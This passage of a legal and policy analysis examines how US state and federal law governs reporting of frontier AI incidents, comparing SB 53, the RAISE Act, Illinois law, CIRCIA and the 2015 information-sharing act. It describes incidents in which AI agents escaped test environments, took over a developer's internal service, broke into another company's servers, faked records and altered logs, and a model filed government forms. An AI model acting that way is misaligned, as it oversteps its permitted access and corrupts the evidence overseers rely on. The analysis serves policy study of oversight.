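The law requires officials to consider national security risks but does not tell them what to conclude. It treats national security as a possible reason for caution, although a threat to national security is also the best reason to call the FBI. One official could therefore cite this clause to withhold a report that another equally conscientious official would send immediately.

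Employees have a more direct route to federal agencies. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", someone responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, who discloses certain dangers to the Attorney General or to "a federal authority". The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The law can protect a disclosure even if no incident has happened. A security engineer who believed that thieves could easily steal a model that could help build a biological weapon might therefore be able to tell the FBI without waiting for a decision by Cal OES.

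This protection does not extend to contractors, who often do safety testing, and it is unclear how many employees are "covered". LawAI also found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so an employee may have the right to report without knowing who would act. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, a trivial sum for these companies, although employees can also sue.

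### Confidentiality, and federal rules as a substitute

California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, along with whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must submit. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents submitted under SB 53, so it might not cover a developer's voluntary message to Cal OES about a harmless theft of weights or a near-miss. Other exemptions could still protect the message, but a careful lawyer might advise the company to call CISA or the FBI instead. A state exemption also does not control what a federal agency does with its own copy, which is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act.

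Under SB 53, developers could follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer could then comply with the state's reporting rules by declaring that it would follow the federal standard. The federal document would not have to require any report to California. If many developers chose this option, their reports would go directly to federal agencies, and California might receive less information than it does now.

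Even voluntary federal guidance could qualify for designation. A developer that opted in would then have to follow it, because failing to meet the designated standard would violate SB 53. No public record shows that Cal OES has designated any document so far.

Federal contracts can also prevent the state from receiving an incident report. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade a developer to disclose an incident that occurred during the work, Cal OES might never receive a report. The contracting agency would probably know about the incident, but other federal agencies might not.

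### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026. Its reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315. The table compares the rules that matter most for information sharing.

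| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
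| If there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Federal sharing | May send incident and whistleblower reports | May send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" | May send incident reports |
| Risks to weigh before sharing | Must "strongly consider" them | May consider them | Must "strongly consider" them |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from state public records law | Exempt from state public records law, including copies sent to other government bodies | Exempt from state public records law |
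| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The shorter deadline could make a difference. Suppose the agents' takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory service had been a reportable incident, and OpenAI had recognised it as one on 5 July, when it took the service offline. A report to California would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour rule would have required one by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

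The start of the reporting period also matters. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation is complete. A "reasonable belief" standard leaves less room for that argument. But neither New York nor Illinois widened the definition of an incident, so they will mostly receive faster reports of the same rare events. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's new office can make rules, which might eventually clarify some of the vaguer terms.

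New York's sharing clause is the most practical of the three. It lists reasons to share, including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. It does not name the federal government, but "other governmental entities" must surely include it. The office has full discretion over whether to share.

New York also avoids a weakness in California's provision for federal substitutes by requiring developers that follow a designated federal standard to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. Illinois requires its emergency agency to designate at least one federal document, but only documents that require independent audits of developers qualify. The federal guidance of October 2026 cannot meet that condition because it is voluntary.

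Illinois has postponed some other duties. Large developers must publish safety frameworks starting 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute does not postpone incident reporting.

### Can states share internal risk assessments?

All three states require large developers to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries may be more valuable to national security agencies than the incident reports, because they can cover unreleased models and dangers that have not yet caused harm.

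Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information, and give the example of an assessment locked away in an Illinois agency. They seem to be referring to a clause that requires the agency and the Attorney General to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports about internal use "to only personnel with a specific need to know the information".

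That wording does not forbid federal sharing outright. It does not require the personnel to work for the state, and an NSA analyst studying a model's hacking abilities could plausibly need to know. The bigger obstacle is the sharing clause, which permits Illinois officials to transmit reports of critical safety incidents but does not mention the summaries. Because the legislature named only the reports, a cautious official would probably conclude that the summaries could not be passed on.

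The complaint is therefore largely right about Illinois, and it also applies to California, whose SB 53 has almost the same need-to-know clause. SB 53's permission to share covers incident and whistleblower reports but not the summaries. New York, by contrast, expressly allows its office to send the summaries to other government bodies, although it restricts access to authorised personnel.

Another difficulty is that the California and Illinois clauses restrict access to "any reports related to internal use", which would include some incident reports. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so a report about it might have been subject to the need-to-know rule even though the law allows officials to forward incident reports. The sensible reading is that officials could still send it to the FBI or CISA, but only to people who needed it. A hurried official might not be confident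 enough to rely on that reading.

Better sharing would not help if the assessments were poor. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a duty but doesn't have to meet minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to do less rigorous assessments or skip them.

### Inside Cal OES

California receives incident reports through a cybersecurity office. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the secure portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can also report incidents.

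An incident report that reaches the centre has a promising route to federal agencies. The statute governing the centre, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives it representatives from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, as well as from state bodies. It also requires the centre to work closely with the Department of Homeland Security's cyber operations centre, now part of CISA, and to share cyber threat information it receives from private companies. A Cal OES official who wanted to alert the FBI or CISA could use these existing links instead of a public tip line.

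SB 53 probably governs the reports themselves, because it deals specifically with incident reports and lets officials decide whether to transmit them, although the duty to coordinate is stronger than this permission. A report about hackers inside a developer's network would very likely contain cyber threat information, but a report that a model had deceived its developer might contain none. FBI representatives at the centre also do not automatically have access to everything in the portal, especially reports about internal use.

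The rules for a newer channel at the same centre appear to prevent it from passing information to federal agencies. By 1 January 2027 the centre must produce an AI cybersecurity "playbook", a set of procedures for sharing information about threats. Companies that supply AI services to the state will have to report threats and vulnerabilities affecting those services, and other organisations may be able to share information voluntarily. The centre must consult a federal playbook on the same subject when it writes its own, but the statute makes threat information shared under the California playbook confidential and allows it to go only to approved state employees and contractors, "notwithstanding any other law".

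On its face, that rules out CISA and the FBI. If a developer sold its model to a California agency and reported a flaw under the playbook, the state could fix its own systems but could not pass the threat information on, so the company would have to tell CISA directly. The state could share the same facts with federal agencies if they came in an SB 53 report, so whether a federal agency heard about the flaw might depend on which form the company used.

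Forwarding a report matters more because Cal OES can do little else with it. LawAI found that the agency lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Cal OES also cannot collect foreign intelligence on whoever stole a model. Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but loses most of the benefit.

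There is no public record of an SB 53 incident report being sent to a federal agency, though some could have been sent in confidence. There may also have been no reports to send, since no developer has publicly said that it filed one in California. Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to an entry in the state's register of official reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will contain anonymised, aggregated information, and the law does not require Cal OES to include the number of incident reports sent to federal agencies.

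## Must a developer tell the federal government?

A developer usually does not have to tell the federal government about an incident. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to report an incident just because it involves a frontier model. The White House has demanded prompt notification and three agencies have recommended it, but developers face no penalty for ignoring either the demand or the advice. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will probably require the largest developers to report serious intrusions into their own systems once CISA finishes the rule that puts it into effect. Until then, the main binding duties come from defence contracts and securities rules, which cover only some developers and some incidents.

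### The White House's demand

The administration began by asking companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not on the list.

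The accord asks developers to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

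As Mascellino describes the accord, incidents would be reported within the company, up to its board. An auditor who discovered that staff had concealed a break-in would tell the company's directors, not CISA or the FBI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

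The administration took a harder line ten days later, on 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. Axios' *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force declared notification "not optional" that day. The force's four leaders, Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, also warned that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan.

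The leaders named no penalty and no legal basis. A White House task force needs authority from a statute to create a legal duty for private companies, and issuing a statement is not enough. President Biden relied on a statute for a related purpose in October 2023. His order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, safety test results and protection of model weights. The order mainly provided routine information about powerful models and would not have worked as an emergency alert. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

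Developers have reasons to comply even without a legal duty. OpenAI, for example, wanted approval for a model release when it briefed the administration in July. But this pressure depends on what a company needs from the White House at the time. It also leaves companies guessing about what officials expect. Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police was fairly quick counting from when the company discovered the incident, but very late counting from the incident itself. The force's leaders have not explained which starting point they mean.

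Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is responsible for turning the demand into a procedure. According to Stan, his reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The force adopted its charter on 15 October at its first official meeting, which started a 120-day window, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

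In mid-October the system was still a plan, and it involves some difficult choices. Users try to jailbreak popular models constantly, so if the system took in every attempt, the few that mattered would be hard to find. The Defense Department is also an odd place for the government's first point of contact. Like the White House, it leads no part of the federal response to a cyber incident, so its staff would have to pass reports on quickly. If a developer also reported to CISA directly, two parts of the government might work from different accounts of the same event.

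Two other parts of the force's work could affect incident reporting. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord, which could add notification to the companies' pledges. The force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that covers three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

### The October guidance

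On 16 October, a week after the force's demand, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices for handling control incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which companies test models. The last three practices form the document's "Report" stage, and all are voluntary. They are to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10).

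Listing them separately is useful because one message rarely serves all three purposes. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to an agency that was both the victim and part of the government, so it would have been easy to assume the government now knew. A developer that treated notifying the victim and notifying the government as separate tasks would have been less likely to rely on an inbox for tips.

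The guidance also covers incidents that have no outside victim, so a developer with nobody to contact under practice 8 might still have something to tell the government under practice 9. If the guidance had existed when agents took over OpenAI's Artifactory service, it would have given the company a good reason to call CISA.

How often companies notify the government will depend on how they judge severity. NIST, NSA and CISA note that some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. Without a common scoring system, one developer could call the government the same day about an escape that another would only record internally, and both could claim to be following the guidance.

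Whether a company has anything useful to report depends on several practices it adopts before an incident. The agencies advise developers to include reporting in their drills and to give outsiders a way to alert them to incidents. A known contact for such reports at OpenAI could have helped it and Hugging Face connect their evidence sooner.

Practice 5 concerns collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. This is harder when the suspected cause of an incident is an agent with access to the company's systems. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked records or tried to alter logs, so a developer's first report to the government could rely on evidence that its own model had corrupted. The report would be more useful if it identified which facts came from logs that the agents could not have altered.

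A more basic limit is that developers may not detect incidents. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all described models escaping from test environments and hacking real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If that guess is even roughly right, most of these escapes have never become public, and developers may not know about many of them, in which case better notification rules would not help.

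The guidance is mainly for companies that train or test agents, although it says it may also suit companies that deploy them. It does not tell a developer what to do when foreign hackers copy its weights or a customer uses its model for espionage. To report either, the developer would have to use the ordinary channels at CISA and the FBI.

Voluntary guidance can still have some legal effect. A victim who sued a developer for negligence could cite the recommended practices as evidence of what a careful company does, and that argument would be stronger if most of the industry followed them. However, the government has not finished working out the details. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 November, lists incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Both points came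 out of a workshop in May with more than 400 participants.

### What CIRCIA would require

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, after two major cyberattacks exposed the weakness of relying on companies to volunteer information about such attacks. In one, Russian spies got into many networks through SolarWinds software. In the other, ransomware led to the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline. The law will require companies in critical infrastructure to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

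The law lets CISA decide which companies and incidents to cover. The agency proposed criteria in 2024, but the final rule could differ.

The draft rule would very probably cover a large frontier developer. It has no category for AI developers, but it applies to companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, that exceed the federal government's size limit for a small business in their industry. For software companies, that limit is in the tens of millions of dollars of annual revenue, far below what the leading developers earn. The draft also covers a company of any size that knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government. A small laboratory with a powerful model, few customers and no government work might not be covered. CISA estimated that the rule could affect 316,244 entities, according to the National Law Review, so frontier developers would be a tiny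 fraction of those reporting.

**Would the incident be covered?** This depends mainly on whose systems suffered. In CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), a company must report a "substantial" cyber incident that it experiences itself. An incident is substantial if it causes any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's information systems or network;
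- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud provider, similar supplier or supply chain.

The table applies these tests to the kinds of event that matter most here.

| Event | Would the developer have to report it under the draft? | Reason |
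|---|---|---|
| Foreign hackers copy a leading model's weights | Very probably | A substantial loss of confidentiality at the developer |
| A hacker reads an internal staff forum, as at OpenAI in 2023 | Arguable | The developer lost some confidential information, but perhaps not enough |
| A customer uses a model to hack other organisations | No, though the victims might have to | The developer's own systems are intact |
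| Agents take over and overload a developer's internal software service | Arguable | The developer lost control of one service, and then its availability |
| The same agents break into another company | Not for that break-in alone | The loss is at the other company |
| A model submits false forms on a government website | No | Nobody's system is substantially compromised |
| An engineer closes an escape route before an agent uses it | No | The harm must be actual |

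CIRCIA would fill one of the largest gaps in the state laws. California requires a report on stolen weights only if somebody is hurt, but CISA's draft would very likely require one for the theft alone. The draft covers misuse and loss of control much less well. Anthropic would have had no duty to report the espionage campaign it detected in 2025, even though it could see the attackers' activity better than anyone else.

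The draft is hard to apply to a developer's own agents, as the takeover of Artifactory shows. A cyber incident must jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority". OpenAI could argue that it had authorised the agents to carry out a hacking exercise, though the natural reply is that this did not include the takeover. The draft also exempts intrusions carried out in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner, an exception designed for hired security testers. To apply it here, a lawyer would have to explain what good faith means for an AI agent. If OpenAI won either argument, it would not have to report the takeover under the draft, even though it would have to report similar damage by an outside hacker.

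A CIRCIA report would be far more useful to investigators than the "short and plain statement" that California accepts. CISA's draft requires a company to describe the affected systems, the weaknesses that the attackers exploited, their techniques, any technical traces they left and anything it knows about who they are. The company must also send updates promptly when it learns something substantially new, until it has resolved the incident. Those updates would be important in a case like the Hugging Face attack, whose scale emerged only over several weeks.

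The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. The company can have a third party, such as an incident response firm or a lawyer, file the report. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department for a civil lawsuit. A late report doesn't bring an automatic fine, but a court could hold a company in contempt for defying its order.

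CIRCIA also requires CISA to make reports available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving them, whereas state laws leave onward sharing to officials' discretion. A developer's report of a theft could therefore reach the FBI through CISA within four days of the developer recognising the theft, even if the developer took the full 72 hours to report it. A report to California would not satisfy the federal duty, because the draft's exception for duplicate reports covers only reports to other federal agencies.

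None of this is in force. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security delayed it further. In July 2026 the agency expected to finish by September, but on 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A major federal rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so mandatory reporting will almost certainly not begin before 2027.

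In the meantime, CISA has expanded its existing form to record more detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. A developer could use those categories to describe an agent that stole passwords and moved through a network, but they would be little help in describing why a model filled in a visa application.

### Duties that already bind some companies

Some victims of an AI incident must already report it. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain that federal civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents affecting their information and systems, including systems that contractors run for them. Reporting is voluntary for most others. If an AI agent broke into a server at the Department of Agriculture, the department would have to tell CISA, even if the developer did not have to. But the department would first have to notice the incident, and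 Services Australia and the Philadelphia police did not notice theirs.

A standard contract clause requires defence contractors to report cyber incidents that affect "covered defense information" (certain sensitive but unclassified information connected with their contracts) or the systems that hold it. A brochure from DC3, the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, gives the deadline as 72 hours after discovery. The contractor must also keep images of affected systems and other relevant data for 90 days, so that the department can decide whether to assess the damage. DC3 receives the first report, sends a copy to the officials responsible for any contracts that might be affected, and notifies other parts of the government where circumstances require it.

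This channel is well established, but it probably misses most incidents that concern frontier developers. The clause might well cover a model adapted for the military using sensitive defence data, but it might not cover the weights of a general commercial model held on the company's ordinary network, even if a foreign government would value a copy of them far more. Coverage also depends on the type of agreement. The Defense Department's $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, and standard procurement clauses do not automatically apply to such agreements. The parties can add similar duties, but an outsider cannot assume that they did.

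A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule applies to Google's parent, Alphabet, and to Meta, and would apply to a private developer if it listed its shares.

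The theft of a leading model would probably be material, even for a company as large as Alphabet. An escaped agent is a harder case, because the SEC's definition concerns harm to the company's own systems or the information on them. If the agent broke into another company's systems, the developer might face lawsuits or lost business that investors would want to know about, but the break-in would not ordinarily fall under this rule.

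Securities disclosures are public, so the thieves can read them too. The rule therefore allows a delay if the Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify a further delay of up to 60 days, and the SEC can consider additional relief after that.

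Companies normally ask for such a delay through the FBI. This gives a listed developer that has lost its model weights a strong reason to call the bureau within days, and no federal AI rule currently gives it one. But the incentive disappears if the company decides that the incident is not material or is happy to publish without a delay. In the second case, federal investigators might get only a little more notice than everyone else.

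### What the companies have promised

For several years, developers have publicly promised to share information with governments, but most of these promises cover what their models can do, and few cover incidents.

The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023 are probably the closest thing to a promise to report incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. That could include jailbreaks and serious misuse. However, the commitments set no deadline and named no agency to contact. A company could also withhold a particular incident and still truthfully say that it was working towards sharing.

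At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies agreed to give trusted parties, including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate". The agreement mainly concerned how the companies were carrying out their safety commitments, and it leaves each company to judge what is appropriate.

The companies' own safety policies are sometimes more specific. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its baseline standard. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with appropriate authorities about models that reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under either policy, the government might learn that a model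 could help someone build a weapon, but neither policy would necessarily apply if a less capable model entered a stranger's server.

A more useful promise would specify which kinds of incident the company will report, to which agency, and how soon after detection. It would also cover incidents that embarrass the company and have no foreign culprit.

A developer's promise to tell the federal government about incidents could be enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek penalties from developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework said it would inform CISA of any theft of weights within 24 hours, California's Attorney General could arguably sue if it failed to. The state would then be enforcing a duty to the federal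 government that Congress has not created. The risk of a lawsuit also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that could replace this patchwork. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described them in early December. Each would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how closely the government would supervise developers:

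- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

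All three would give developers a regular federal supervisor, an obvious recipient for incident reports. Because CAISSI is also in the Commerce Department, experts who understand the models could see a report early. But the FBI, CISA and the NSA are in other departments. Reports could be slow to reach them from Commerce, as they can be now from Sacramento, unless the final law required the regulator to share urgent reports by a fixed deadline.

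The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could reduce the government's dependence on reports. An evaluator working at OpenAI in early July might have heard about the Artifactory takeover from the engineers handling it, and could have questioned the decision to resume testing two days after the second alert. The benefit would depend on how much access the evaluators had and whether they were free to call the FBI. The draft's liability provisions might also make employees who expect a lawsuit more careful about what they tell evaluators.

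None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore owe one report to a federal regulator and others to California, New York and Illinois, under different definitions and deadlines. A single form that all recipients accepted would avoid much of the duplication and make it harder for a company to give each government a slightly different account.

Even the most ambitious proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would not change much soon. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills left unfinished by then. A new law would also need President Trump's signature, or enough votes in both houses to override a veto.

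## What legal protection does a company have when it shares?

A developer has strong legal protection when it sends federal agencies the technical traces of an attack, but much less when it sends a frank account of its own mistakes. Most of the protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Congress wrote the act with outside hackers in mind, so it fits theft of model weights and hacking by customers better than misbehavior by a developer's own AI agents.

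Lawyers and lobbyists call the law "CISA 2015". CISA, the agency, is separate and would carry on if the act expired.

### What the 2015 information-sharing act allows

The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and both terms depend on what counts as a threat. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

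A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

- suspicious probing of a network;
- a security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one;
- a way of defeating a security control, or of tricking a legitimate user into defeating it;
- the means by which attackers control a hacked system remotely;
- the harm an incident caused, including a description of what the attackers took;
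- any other attribute of a threat, as long as no other law prohibits its disclosure.

A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks traffic from a malicious server. The term excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent, so the act doesn't authorize a company to hack its attackers back.

The U.S. Code lets a company share indicators and defensive measures with the federal government or anyone else "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This phrase sets aside privacy laws that would otherwise stop the company from handing over customer data. The company must be acting to protect a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability, and it must follow the rules on classified information. It can also attach conditions, so a developer could, for example, warn a competitor about an attack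 on condition that the competitor doesn't pass the details on.

Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. For example, it could leave in an email address that attackers used to send malicious links, but would normally remove the name of an employee who received them.

### Where the information goes, and what protects it

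The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to run a portal that accepts indicators and automatically passes them on in real time. Under the U.S. Code, the recipients are the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA is part of Defense, the FBI is part of Justice and CAISI is part of Commerce, so one submission can reach all the departments most relevant to AI incidents. Civil-liberties groups object to giving military and intelligence agencies this access.

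The heads of all seven bodies must agree before any control can delay this automatic relay. Indicators that reach the government in other ways must go to the same bodies as quickly as practicable.

A company that follows the act's rules receives several protections, most of them set out in the same part of the U.S. Code:

- **Lawsuits.** Courts must promptly dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator.
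- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange indicators and help one another with a threat without breaking antitrust law. They still can't fix prices or swap customer lists.
- **Public disclosure.** Agencies must withhold indicators from anyone who requests them under the federal Freedom of Information Act or state equivalents.
- **Legal privilege and trade secrets.** Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive either.
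- **Regulation.** No federal, state or local government may use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, although indicators can inform new cybersecurity rules.

The confidentiality clause in California's law may not cover a voluntary message to Cal OES about a theft that hurt nobody. The federal act also helps here, because it would exempt any cyber threat indicators in the message from the state's public records law.

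To be protected against lawsuits, a company that sends indicators to the federal government by email, web form or automated feed must generally use the Homeland Security portal. The exceptions are follow-up messages about an indicator it has already shared, and messages to its own regulator about a threat. A developer that emailed the White House instead of using the portal might still be allowed to share, but it could lose that protection.

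This could be a problem for the reporting system that Emil Michael is designing for the Super Intelligence Force. The act lets the president designate a second portal, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. If Michael's system ran inside the Defense Department, a company that used it to send indicators electronically could lose its strongest protection. Routing the submissions through Homeland Security would avoid the problem.

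Federal agencies may use what they receive only for listed purposes. These include protecting systems, identifying the source of a threat, and responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. They also include investigating and prosecuting computer fraud, espionage and trade secret theft. The list is broad enough that the NSA could search its foreign intelligence for a server address that a developer reported, and prosecutors could use the same address in a criminal case.

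Sharing under the act is voluntary. According to the U.S. Code, the act does not allow an agency to demand information or to make a federal contract conditional on receiving indicators. The White House's statement that notification is "not optional" therefore cannot rest on this law.

### Is the act in force?

The act has depended on temporary renewals since 2025. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a funding law on 3 February.

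That law extended the act to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). It changed only the act's end date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. A further stopgap moved that date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

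Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains that companies can continue to share information after the act lapses, but without its protections. Other privacy laws then apply in full. Information shared before the lapse remains protected.

A lapse would be most awkward during an incident. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face began on 8 December, the developer's first report could be fully protected while its more detailed updates had no protection. Congress might restore the protections retroactively, as it did in February, but a company's lawyers could not count on that when deciding whether to send an update.

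Evidence that the uncertainty has reduced sharing is limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That matters for frontier developers because they have less experience of these arrangements than established security companies.

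The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee and wants to attach a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a 10-year extension but the Senate version does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to include the extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office also want a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

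Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Paul will lose the chair in January. That makes a long renewal in 2027 more likely but does not change the expiry on 11 December.

### Does it fit an AI incident?

The act clearly covers the theft of model weights, because an intruder has harmed the confidentiality of information on the developer's system. It also covers a customer who uses a model to hack a hospital, because that is a cybersecurity threat and the act doesn't limit a company to sharing information about attacks on itself. The act therefore covers misuse better than CISA's draft reporting rule does, although sharing under the act is voluntary.

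The definition of a threat does not mention humans or outsiders, so it could cover an AI agent that leaves its test environment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took unauthorised action against another company's systems, so technical traces of the attack would very probably qualify as indicators.

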